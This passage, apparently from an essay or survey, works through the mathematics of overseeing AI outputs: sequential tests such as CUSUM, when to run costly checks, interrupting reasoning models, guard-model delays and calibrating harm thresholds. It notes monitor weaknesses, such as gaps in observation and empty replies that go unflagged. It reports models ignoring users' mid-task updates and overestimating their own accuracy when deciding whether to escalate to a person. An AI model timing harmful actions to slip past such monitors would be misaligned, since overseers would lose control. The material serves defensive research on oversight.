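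If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because a "yes" proves that the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen, even though this test can't identify the gap by itself. If the robot hears the object land, the gap isn't a canyon, and the robot should then check whether it is indoors. If it hears nothing, the gap isn't a staircase, and the robot should look for a way around it, because finding one would rule out the canyon and leave only the hole. This plan has an expected utility of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for any plan that begins with another test.

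Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule would make some further computation, the best policy would too. The myopic rule often stops too early, but if it would stop now and in every situation that could follow, the best policy also stops. An overseer can therefore trust the one-check calculation when it comes out in favour of a check, but not when it comes out against one. The theorem assumes that nothing else happens while the overseer thinks, which holds for a command that software is holding back but not for a stream that keeps running.

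AMV-Guard avoided this problem by looking two checks ahead, but other cases may need three or more.

### Planning a sequence of checks

Hay and colleagues handle sequences of any length with a metalevel decision process. It is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, applied to thinking instead of acting. The state is the list of results so far. At each state, the decision maker either performs another computation, at a cost of $c$, or stops and takes the option that looks best. The value of following a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

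$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of computations the policy performs, $S_N$ is the state in which it stops, and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected utility of option $i$ given the results by then.

$N$ itself may have no upper limit, even though its average does, as the previous section explained. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulation of the uncertain option doubles or halves the odds that it is the better one. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy continues while successes and failures differ by no more than one. Whenever they are equal, there is a four-in-nine chance that they will be equal again two simulations later, so the process can go on for any length of time, though very long runs are rare.

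*Learning to Select Computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) introduces Bayesian metalevel policy search, which learns an approximate solution to a metalevel decision process because solving one exactly is often impractical. Before costs, a computation is worth at least its myopic value, because the decision maker can always decide right after it, and at most the value of perfect information. In the 20% example, the myopic value is 0 and the value of perfect information is 8. The plan with two checks is worth 5.24 before costs, which is between these bounds.

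The method estimates the value of a computation $C$ as a weighted mixture:

$$\widehat{\text{VOC}}(C) = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1(C) + w_2\,\text{VPI} + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}(C) - w_4\,\text{cost}(C).$$

$\text{VOI}_1$ is the myopic value, and $\text{VPI}$ is the value of perfect information about everything. $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the value of perfect information about only the facts relevant to the same options as $C$. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1, while $w_4$ can exceed 1 because one computation may commit the decision maker to further computations. The program tests different weights on thousands of simulated decisions and keeps those that produce the most reward.

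Callaway and colleagues tested the learned rule on a problem of when to stop gathering evidence. It came within 5.2% of the best possible score at every penalty on computation they tried, and it beat the myopic rule by 7% to 36% wherever the best policy made more than one observation. They also fitted a similar mixture directly to the exact values. The value of perfect information received more weight than the myopic value when the penalty was low, and the myopic value received all the weight when the penalty was high. This makes sense because the myopic value treats the next observation as the last, which is accurate when only one is worth making.

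In their most practical example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate because of tornado risk, and can first run a limited number of slow weather simulations. Evacuating a city carries a loss of 1 and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit carries a loss of 20, so the manager should evacuate when the probability of a bad hit is above 5%. Each city starts at 10%. One reassuring simulation lowers that to 5%, which leaves the manager indifferent, and a second lowers it to 3.3%. The myopic value of the first simulation is therefore zero, as it was for the first check on the 20% output.

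The learned rule did better than spreading the simulations evenly across the cities, and it took one to three milliseconds to choose each simulation. But an even spread is a weak baseline, and all the tests used small artificial problems. The method also needs an exact model of how each computation changes beliefs, and an overseer would have to estimate that model from past outputs.

### Adding up weak signals

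Many monitors give weak evidence at every step, and the overseer has to decide when there is enough to act on. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a basic version of this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the overseer divides the probability of that observation if the output is harmful by its probability if the output is safe, and adds the natural logarithm of the result to a running sum. The overseer judges the output harmful when the sum reaches an upper boundary and safe when it reaches a lower one. For error rates of 1% in each direction, Wald's formula gives boundaries of about 4.6 and −4.6.

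The probe from the table above fires on 60% of harmful steps and 5% of safe ones. Each firing adds $\ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48$ to the sum, and each step where it doesn't fire adds $\ln(0.40/0.95) = -0.87$. Starting from zero, two firings in a row bring the sum to 4.97, and the test classifies the output as harmful. Six steps in a row without a firing bring it to −5.19, and the test classifies the output as safe.

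Wald's test assumes that the output is harmful or safe from the beginning. But an agent can do an hour of sound work and then go wrong. If the overseer simply kept adding, a hundred safe steps would bring the sum to about −70 on average, and it would then take about 65 harmful steps to reach 4.6. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which never lets the sum fall below zero:

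$$C_{n+1} = \max\!\left(0,\; C_n + \ln\frac{P(x_{n+1}\mid \text{harmful})}{P(x_{n+1}\mid \text{safe})}\right).$$

The overseer intervenes when $C_n$ exceeds a threshold. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) describes CUSUM as a series of Wald tests with a lower boundary of zero. Each time a test ends in favor of no change, a new one begins. A threshold of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ per step, so a threshold of $\ln 100$, about 4.6, guarantees an average of at least 100 safe steps before a false alarm.

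With this probe and this threshold, two firings in a row trigger an intervention. A single firing raises the sum to 2.48, and three steps without a firing return it to zero. If the probe fires, doesn't fire on the next step, and then fires again, the sum reaches 4.10, just short of the threshold.

| Trigger | Average safe steps before a false alarm | Average harmful steps before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
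| Any single firing | 20 | 1.7 |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 4.6 | about 370 | about 4.1 |

CUSUM makes false alarms far rarer but allows between two and three more harmful steps. Even so, it would interrupt about four in ten safe runs of 200 steps. Raising the threshold to 6.9 guarantees at least 1,000 safe steps on average before a false alarm, but delays detection by about two more steps. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each step can do, which the CUSUM formula doesn't include. For agent runs that may fail at their task, *E-valuator* (2025) limits false alarms over the whole run, using a kind of sequential test called an e-process.

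An overseer can also use a CUSUM score to decide when to run a better check. *SafeDream* (2026) uses one to detect attackers who lead a chatbot towards harmful content over several turns of conversation. Each turn may look only slightly suspicious, but in a real attack the score keeps climbing. The system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, and runs an additional analysis when the score is in a "gray zone" just below it. In the recursion, a low score corresponds to waiting, a middle score to checking and a high score to acting.

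### When looking costs something

CUSUM reads every step, which is reasonable for a probe but takes a lot of compute for a large model. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) adds a limit on the number of observations before the change. The rule it analyses tracks the probability that the change has already happened. It raises an alarm when that probability exceeds an upper threshold and takes observations only when the probability is above a lower one. While the monitor is off, the probability gradually rises, because the change could have happened unobserved, until it passes the lower threshold and the monitor turns back on. For practical settings, the limit on false alarms determines the upper threshold and the limit on observations determines the lower one, so an engineer can choose them separately.

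The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that with normally distributed observations and moderate limits on false alarms, the rule cut the number of observations by more than half while staying within 10% of the usual delay. Skipping observations at a rate fixed in advance did much worse, because it skips as often when suspicion is high as when it is low.

Banerjee and Veeravalli extended the idea to CUSUM. Their version lets the score fall below zero, then switches the monitor off and raises the score by a fixed amount per step until it is back at zero. The monitor therefore stays off longer when the last evidence was more reassuring. If the fixed amount is 0.1, a silent step at a score of zero leaves the score at −0.87 and turns the monitor off for nine steps. That may be acceptable for a long answer whose harm builds up gradually, but it guards poorly against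 a delete command, which could easily fall within those nine steps.

### Signals that repeat themselves

Adding up log-likelihood ratios is correct only if each observation brings new evidence. A probe that fires on one token because of an alarming phrase will probably fire on the next token for the same reason. If the second firing only repeats the first, the total stays at 2.48 instead of rising to 4.97. That is below the threshold of 4.6, so the overseer shouldn't intervene.

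Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested how well CUSUM detects the token in real text at which a language model starts to make things up, which is a matter of accuracy, not safety. In theory, the features of each token carried enough information to detect this after an average of about 1.3 tokens, with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third. When each miss was counted as a delay to the end of the text, the average was 56 to 66 tokens. Because the texts averaged about 120 tokens, this false-alarm rate meant roughly one false alarm for every clean text.

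Most of the improvement over a simple detector came from scoring individual tokens better. Replacing a linear score with a nonlinear one cut the detection delay from 30.8 tokens to 17.9, and adding CUSUM cut it to 13.4. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, reached 11.5, but that last improvement was within the noise. The network's successive scores had a correlation of 0.94, so a formula that treated them as independent underestimated the delay, predicting 5.9 tokens. An overseer with a poor monitor would probably gain more from improving the monitor than from refining the stopping rule.

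### Is choosing the checks too costly?

Working out the best sequence of checks could take more computation than the checks it saves. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that several versions of the problem are hard in the worst case. Choosing which options to evaluate is NP-hard, even when each evaluation takes a single step and has only two possible results. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. Choosing tests to identify the true state, as the robot had to, is PSPACE-hard, which is generally thought to be harder still.

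Lin, Kolobov and colleagues prove a seemingly more encouraging result in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. Deciding when to think and when to act is at most polynomially harder than running the underlying planning program to the end. Their agent chooses only whether to keep running one program, whereas Conitzer and Sandholm's chooses among many tests, and the number of possible test sequences grows rapidly. But Lin and colleagues also conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical. Setting up the problem may require running the planner to the end, which metareasoning is meant to avoid. The agent would also have to decide how long to spend on metareasoning, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

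Neither paper rejects metareasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm say that their results are not an argument against it, and Lin and colleagues test approximations. In these, the agent evaluates the next bit of thinking as if it would be the last, but repeats the calculation at every step, so it can in fact continue. This worked well in their experiments. Repeating the calculation doesn't help, though, when the first of two checks looks worthless, because the agent stops before considering the second.

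An overseer can do most of the computation before the run starts. The recursion is small when there is only one probability to track and a few possible responses. For a run of 200 steps, with 1,000 levels of probability and a probe that either fires or stays silent, backward induction takes about 400,000 simple calculations, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds at most. This produces a table of thresholds for each step. During the run, the overseer only has to update the probability and compare it with the thresholds for the current step.

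When a single probability can't capture everything that matters about the prefix, the overseer can instead learn a rule for when to intervene. Ehab and colleagues cut off each training example after every paragraph, made the model answer at once and recorded whether the answer was right. This took about four days on four graphics processors for one model with seven billion parameters. They then trained a small addition to the model to decide when to stop. In use, it runs only at the end of a paragraph, and it shortened reasoning by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy. A developer does this preparation once, but has to repeat it if the monitored model changes enough to make the old examples misleading.

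## Can output and monitoring be treated as anytime algorithms?

*OS-Pruner* can end a model's reasoning after any paragraph because the model can then give its best answer so far. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for procedures with this property in the 1980s, and Horvitz developed nearly the same idea as "flexible computation". *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) defines an anytime algorithm as one that we can stop at any moment to get a solution, and whose solutions improve with computing time. For example, a route planner might start with some route through all the cities and keep shortening it.

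The AI's output and the monitor that reads it are both procedures that might fit this definition. If stopping either one early yields nothing usable, an overseer who follows rules for anytime algorithms will make bad decisions.

### When to look if looking has a price

A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer after each amount of computing time. Hansen and Zilberstein use a more detailed version for decisions made while the algorithm runs, $\Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)$, which is the probability that an answer of quality $q_i$ will have quality $q_j$ after a further time $\Delta t$. They write $U(q,t)$ for the utility of an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$, which is often the value of the answer minus a penalty for the time taken.

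If checking the algorithm's progress takes no time or computation, the overseer can check after every step and use backward induction to decide whether to continue. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the myopic rule, which looks only one step ahead, is sufficient when each step is expected to improve the answer by less than the one before and each further delay does at least as much harm as the last. The rule can stop the algorithm too soon when early steps bring little improvement and later ones bring a lot, as may happen in the search for a proof.

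If each look costs $C$, the overseer must choose how long to run the algorithm, and whether to look at the end of that time or stop without looking:

$$V(q_i,t) = \max_{\Delta t}\,\max\Big\{\sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,U(q_j,t+\Delta t),\;\; \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V(q_j,t+\Delta t) - C\Big\}.$$

Suppose a program has a rough answer worth 10. Each minute, there is a 20% chance that it finds a good answer worth 30, which it can't improve. Each minute subtracts 1 from the net value, as does each look at the answer, and there is no deadline.

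| Plan | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | 10.0 |
| Run for seven minutes, then stop without looking | 18.8 |
| Look every minute | 20.0 |
| Look every two minutes | 21.7 |
| Look every three minutes | 21.8 |
| Look every four minutes | 21.5 |

If the overseer looks every $k$ minutes, each round costs $k+1$ and ends the search with probability $1-0.8^k$. The expected total cost is then $(k+1)/(1-0.8^k)$, which is lowest at three minutes. If a look cost 2, the best interval would be four minutes. If it cost more than about 2.6, the overseer should never look and should take whatever the program has after seven minutes.

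A similar calculation works for harm. Suppose a sound run turns harmful with a small probability $r$ at each step and then does harm $\ell$ per step until the overseer looks. If a look always detects the harm, looking every $k$ steps costs $C/k$ per step and lets through about $r\ell k/2$ of harm per step. The total is lowest at

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{r\ell}}.$$

With $C=0.5$ and $r=0.1\%$, the overseer should check every ten steps if a harmful step causes a loss of 10, and every step if it causes a loss of 1,000. A fixed interval makes sense only while the steps look alike, so the overseer should check a proposal to delete "old_build" even when no check is scheduled.

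Both calculations assume that a look reveals the true state, but Hansen and Zilberstein note that it often doesn't. For example, we can measure the length of the planner's current route without knowing how much shorter the best one is.

### What an interrupted model leaves behind

Half a list of travel tips is still useful, but a proof with a missing step may prove nothing. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave a worse result than stopping it before it starts or letting it finish. For example, if the agent has moved half of a project's files but hasn't yet updated the code that refers to them, stopping it leaves the project broken.

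A reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, may have no answer when it runs out of time. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore counts unfinished responses separately from right and wrong ones under a token limit. Researchers can get an answer by ending the reasoning and prompting the model to respond. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) does this at a series of token counts and averages the scores at each count to produce a performance profile. Its scoring can give a trip plan partial credit for each constraint it satisfies, whereas a maths answer is either right or wrong. Developers can also train models for interruption. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) describes a training objective that rewards good answers at every token limit, not only at full length.

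In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of interrupting models that have no such training. They let each model reason to the end, then cut the reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its length and continued from there. The main tests ran three open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2) on maths and programming problems.

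When the researchers ended the reasoning and required an answer, accuracy generally rose with the length of reasoning completed, much as it would with an anytime algorithm. But when they ended it early on hard problems, some final answers were up to ten times as long as usual because the model kept reasoning inside the answer, often in code comments on programming tasks. So ending the reasoning early doesn't necessarily save much time, and a profile that counts only reasoning tokens understates how much computation an early answer takes.

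Asking a model to hurry could be worse than forcing it to answer. Qwen and GPT-OSS usually gave shorter responses, but on hard problems they sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Accuracy also fell when new information arrived partway through, by up to 60% when it came late. Models often treated the update as possibly not genuine and continued with the original problem. This was fixed on the two easier maths sets, but only partly on harder problems, by adding a sentence that said the user had confirmed the update. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, ran a related test on web agents, whose earlier clicks may already have changed the site by the time the update arrives.

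### Is it better to stop at a good answer?

A model can also reach a correct answer and then change it to a wrong one as it keeps reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the probability $\pi_t$ that the answer the model would give now is correct from the probability $\Phi_t$ that its final answer will be correct. Stopping now changes expected accuracy by $\pi_t - \Phi_t$.

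A monitor that predicts only the final result estimates $\Phi_t$, which isn't enough to decide whether to stop. Two runs may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. The overseer should stop the first and let the second continue. Similarly, in safety monitoring, knowing that an agent's run has a 5% chance of ending in harm isn't enough to decide whether to stop it, because the overseer also needs to know what state stopping would leave behind.

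Zhou and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. They found 379 points in its reasoning where it would already have answered correctly, and generated four new continuations from each. Continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

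Even a stopping rule with access to the right answers would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 points for one with seven billion parameters, though it would have saved 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 practical rules tested on the smaller model both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens. These were small models with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but the result suggests that stopping early is mainly a way to save compute.

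In another test, the researchers inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of these points. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. If the overseer can safely wait, the model may therefore correct an alarming partial output itself.

Performance profiles can mislead if researchers average only the runs that are still going. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 8.5 points when the same runs were followed over time. Average accuracy among unfinished runs still fell by 8.3 points, because the easier problems had finished and dropped out, which lowered the average by 16.8 points. Someone who saw only that fall could conclude that longer reasoning reduces accuracy. An overseer who compares harm rates in short and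 long agent runs could make the same mistake. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes assigning token limits to runs at random, which would avoid it.

### A monitor that needs time to decide

Some monitors become steadily more accurate when given more time. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests CoLaGuard, a guard model that reasons through repeated internal computation instead of writing text. As the researchers increased its reasoning from zero to six steps, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 80.92 to 83.78, and its time per query rose from 236 to 342 milliseconds. A guard that writes out its reasoning took about 4,408 milliseconds, long enough for a chatbot producing 50 tokens a second to write another 220 tokens.

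The improvement from reasoning was under three points, and other evidence suggests that it can be zero. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier matched a much larger reasoning guard, and that adding written reasoning to the same model didn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. According to the paper, current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. But if a monitor's performance profile is flat, meaning that more computation doesn't improve its verdicts, the overseer should take its first verdict.

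Other monitors give no verdict until they finish. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used three general reasoning models as safety monitors: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When limited to 16 tokens, each model returned no valid scores in 100 attempts, because hidden reasoning used up the tokens. The scoring software gave the empty replies a default score, so nothing signalled the failure.

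The model o3 needed about 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time on harmless prompts, and about 117 on harmful prompts with an attack string attached. The two sets of prompts also differed in length, so harmfulness may not explain the gap, but a time limit that works on ordinary traffic could still fail during an attack. An empty reply should count as a failed check, and any irreversible action awaiting that check should stay on hold.

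A monitor's accuracy also depends on how much of the output it has. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors checked written reasoning for errors, not for safety problems. Their balanced accuracy was 61.4% when they judged one step at a time and 63.7% when they judged the whole text (guessing scores 50%). The two conditions differed in several ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of judging early.

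If the output continues while the monitor is still running, an accurate verdict can come too late to prevent much harm. In *FreoStream*, Wang and colleagues run a slower verifier in parallel with the token-by-token guard and block the output only if both flag it as unsafe. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but the user can keep reading while the verifier runs.

Suppose a monitor that reasons for $d$ seconds misses a share $m(d)$ of harmful outputs. A harmful output does 100 units of harm per second for ten seconds, or 1,000 in total. If the output continues during the check, the expected harm is

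$$p\,\big[\,1000\,m(d) + 100\,d\,(1-m(d))\,\big].$$

If software holds the output back, a harmful output that the monitor catches does no harm, but every user has to wait. The table uses invented miss rates, a 1% probability of harm, false alarms on 5% of safe outputs, a loss of 10 for each stop, and a loss of 0.05 for each second of waiting.

| Reasoning time | Harmful outputs missed | Cost if the output continues | Cost if software holds it |
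|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 30% | 3.92 | 3.59 |
| 1 second | 15% | 2.93 | 2.13 |
| 2 seconds | 10% | 3.39 | 1.69 |
| 4 seconds | 8% | 5.07 | 1.59 |

Of these reasoning times, one second is best if the output continues while the monitor reasons, and four seconds is best if software holds the output. A slow monitor is therefore better suited to checking a tool call before it runs than to watching text that the user is already reading.

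### Controllers for the length of reasoning

Language-model researchers have used the value of computation mostly to decide how long a model should reason. In an early example, De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, scored a piece of reasoning $z$ on a question $x$ with the correct answer $y$ as

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma \log \ell(z).$$

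Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, $\ell(z)$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for length. The score is high when the reasoning makes the correct answer much more likely in few tokens. The researchers generated four pieces of reasoning per question, kept the best-scoring one that led to the correct answer, and trained the model on it. Across three small models, this cut output by 20% to 27% compared with an earlier training method, with similar accuracy. One of them, Mistral 7B, averaged 32 tokens of reasoning on easy questions and 125 on hard ones.

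This reward scores a complete piece of reasoning, but a controller has to decide partway through. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) treats repeated revision of a program as an optimal stopping problem, with a reward for code quality and a penalty for each revision. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the penalties accumulated steadily. Because returns diminish, the best policy uses the same quality threshold for stopping in every round. The software also keeps the best version so far, so quality can't fall, but an overseer doesn't have this protection once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

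*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate four-billion-parameter model to control another model's reasoning. At paragraph breaks, the controller can let the reasoning continue, or tell the model to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps or finish. Training rewards correct answers, with a bonus for those shorter than other correct attempts, and penalizes all wrong answers equally.

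MetaCtrl raised average accuracy by 4.7 points and cut output by 53.3% on a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters. That is more than the gain Zhou and colleagues found for perfect stopping, but MetaCtrl also changes how the model reasons, and the tests differed. Some of the gains are also uncertain. For example, the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% on the AIME 2024 maths competition is two more problems out of 30. On a larger DeepSeek model, average accuracy across four tests barely changed (62.1% compared with 62.3%), but output still fell by 45.6%. The training reward counts only the controlled model's tokens, not the controller's own computation.

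*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) does count the controller's work against the overall budget. The system, developed at Meta, reviews an agent's progress, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the resources it would use, and assigns the work. On ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct programs, it scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5, compared with 63.7% for a simpler controller with the same workers and budget. With small budgets, the time spent on control could make results worse. The controller estimates value by prompting the model for a judgement, not by calculation.

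All these controllers optimise task performance for the computation they use, and none is a safety system. MetaCtrl's reward makes an arithmetic slip as bad as deleting a developer's documents. A safety controller would need a penalty that grows with the harm, including harm done before the run ends. Stating the stakes in a model's prompt may not be enough, since *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites evidence that the number of points at stake only weakly affects how reasoning models divide a token budget.

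The meaning of "stop" would also have to change. When MetaCtrl stops the reasoning, the model answers sooner. In an agent, the equivalent could be running a delete command with less thought, whereas an overseer stops the agent to prevent the command from running. A safety controller would need separate options for ending the reasoning and blocking the action, and it would have to account for the state in which each leaves the task.

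Such a controller would also be harder to train. Software can check millions of maths answers, but harmful actions are rare and often need a person to identify them. MetaCtrl learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would contain a harmful one. Developers would therefore have to build test cases in which harm is much more common than in ordinary use. They would then need to correct the controller for the lower rate of harm in real use, or it would intervene far too often.

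## What if the probabilities and costs are not known?

The main objection to the theory is that it requires numbers a real overseer may not know. The worked examples assumed that the overseer knows the probability of harm, and that a missed harm is 100 times as bad as stopping the output. In practice, the overseer has only a monitor's score, which may not be an accurate probability, and someone has to decide how much worse a missed harm is than a stopped output. Both numbers are hardest to get right for rare, severe harms, because there are few past cases to show how often they happen or how much damage they do.

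### How much the price matters

Without a further check, the overseer should stop an output when the probability of harm is above $s/L$, the cost of stopping divided by the cost of a missed harm. If the assumed $L$ rises tenfold, the threshold falls to a tenth of its value. The table applies this to the earlier check, which costs 0.5 and flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of safe ones, with the cost of stopping still at 10.

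| Assumed loss from a missed harm | Stop above (no check available) | Range in which checking is best | Best choice at a 1% probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.2% to 49% | Continue |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.11% to 8.3% | Check |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011% to 0.89% | Stop |

For an output with a 1% probability of harm, each row gives a different answer. But a rough estimate of the loss can still be good enough. If the overseer knows only that the loss is between 300 and 3,000, checking is the best choice for every loss in that range when the probability of harm is between about 0.38% and 2.9%. If the loss could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, no probability makes checking the best choice across the whole range.

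An overseer that is unsure how large the loss would be can use the average loss, as long as the size of the loss doesn't depend on how likely harm is. For severe harms, that average depends mostly on the worst cases. If a harmful output usually causes a loss of 1,000 but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, the average is 10,990 and the stopping threshold is about 0.09%. If the chance of the extreme loss is 0.1% instead, the average is 1,999 and the threshold is 0.5%. Hardly anyone has enough data on disasters to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

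The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out what an existing threshold implies. An overseer that stops outputs when the probability of harm exceeds $t$ is acting as if a missed harm is $1/t$ times as bad as stopping. A filter that blocks an answer when harm is more likely than not implies that a missed harm is only twice as bad as an interruption. That might be reasonable for mildly rude text, but not for a command that could delete a developer's only copy of some documents. Calculating this ratio is an easy way to find thresholds that nobody would defend.

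### When a score is not a probability

The backwards calculation assumes that the monitor is calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in a hundred of the outputs that a calibrated monitor scores at 1% turn out to be harmful.

A monitor can be calibrated on its test data but badly miscalibrated in use. Suppose developers train one on equal numbers of harmful and safe outputs, and it gives an output a score of 99%. If only one output in a thousand is harmful in ordinary use, the real probability that the output is harmful is about 9%. If one in ten thousand is harmful, it is about 1%, which is at the stopping threshold. The developers can correct the score with Bayes' rule, but only if they know the real rate of harm.

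Measuring low probabilities also takes a lot of data. If none of $n$ similar outputs was harmful, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about $3/n$. At that confidence level, it takes about 3,000 harmless examples to show that the probability is under 0.1%, and 30,000 to show that it is under 0.01%. Someone has to examine all of them, and they have to resemble the output in question.

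### What models do when they have to choose

An AI agent faces a version of the overseer's problem whenever it could ask a person instead of acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied how language models make this choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's decision is right, $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong decision and $c_\ell$ the labour cost of asking a person. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$, so the model should escalate, meaning hand the decision to a person, when $p$ is below

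$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

This is the $s/L$ rule, written in terms of the probability of being right. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

The paper also proves that any constant bias in the model's estimates raises the expected cost. If the model overestimates $p$ by $\mu$, it sometimes acts when it should ask, which can lose up to $\mu c_w$ more than asking would have. This maximum loss grows with the cost of an error. With a bias of five percentage points, it is a fifth of the cost of asking when an error costs four times as much as asking, and five times the cost of asking when an error costs 100 times as much.

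The experiments used eight models and records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic Wikipedia comments and films. They measured whether the models predicted those decisions correctly, so they mostly tested for task failure, not safety. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, such as "91% of applications were approved", but gave no costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different accuracies. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses a 50% escalation rate, and from it we can calculate the cost ratio implied by the model's choices.

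| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in units of the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite ratio |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line was still above 50% at perfect accuracy. It comes from extending a straight line through noisy data, so I read it only as "escalates most of the time". The spread among the other models is still large, and size doesn't explain it, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. A developer who replaces one model with another could therefore change the implied weight on errors fivefold without noticing.

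The models also misjudged their own accuracy. To estimate what a model believed, the researchers left out the accuracy figure and looked for the stated accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. An overseer that checked only averages would have thought GPT-5-mini well calibrated, since its believed accuracy averaged 80% and its actual accuracy averaged 78%. But the model underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

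Telling a model the costs helped most when it could also reason at length before choosing. The next test measured how often models made the better choice when told that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
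| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation: read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

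Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the trained model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When errors cost four times as much as asking, which is when the exact figure mattered most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. So training can teach a model to apply the rule, but the model still needs a good probability estimate. The study also treated the costs as known and fixed, which the paper lists as a limitation.

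### Setting an error budget instead

An overseer can set a limit on how often it interrupts acceptable outputs, instead of estimating how bad a harm would be. A limit of 5% on these false alarms, for instance, is easy to state and to test. But each time the overseer checks the output, it has another chance of raising a false alarm.

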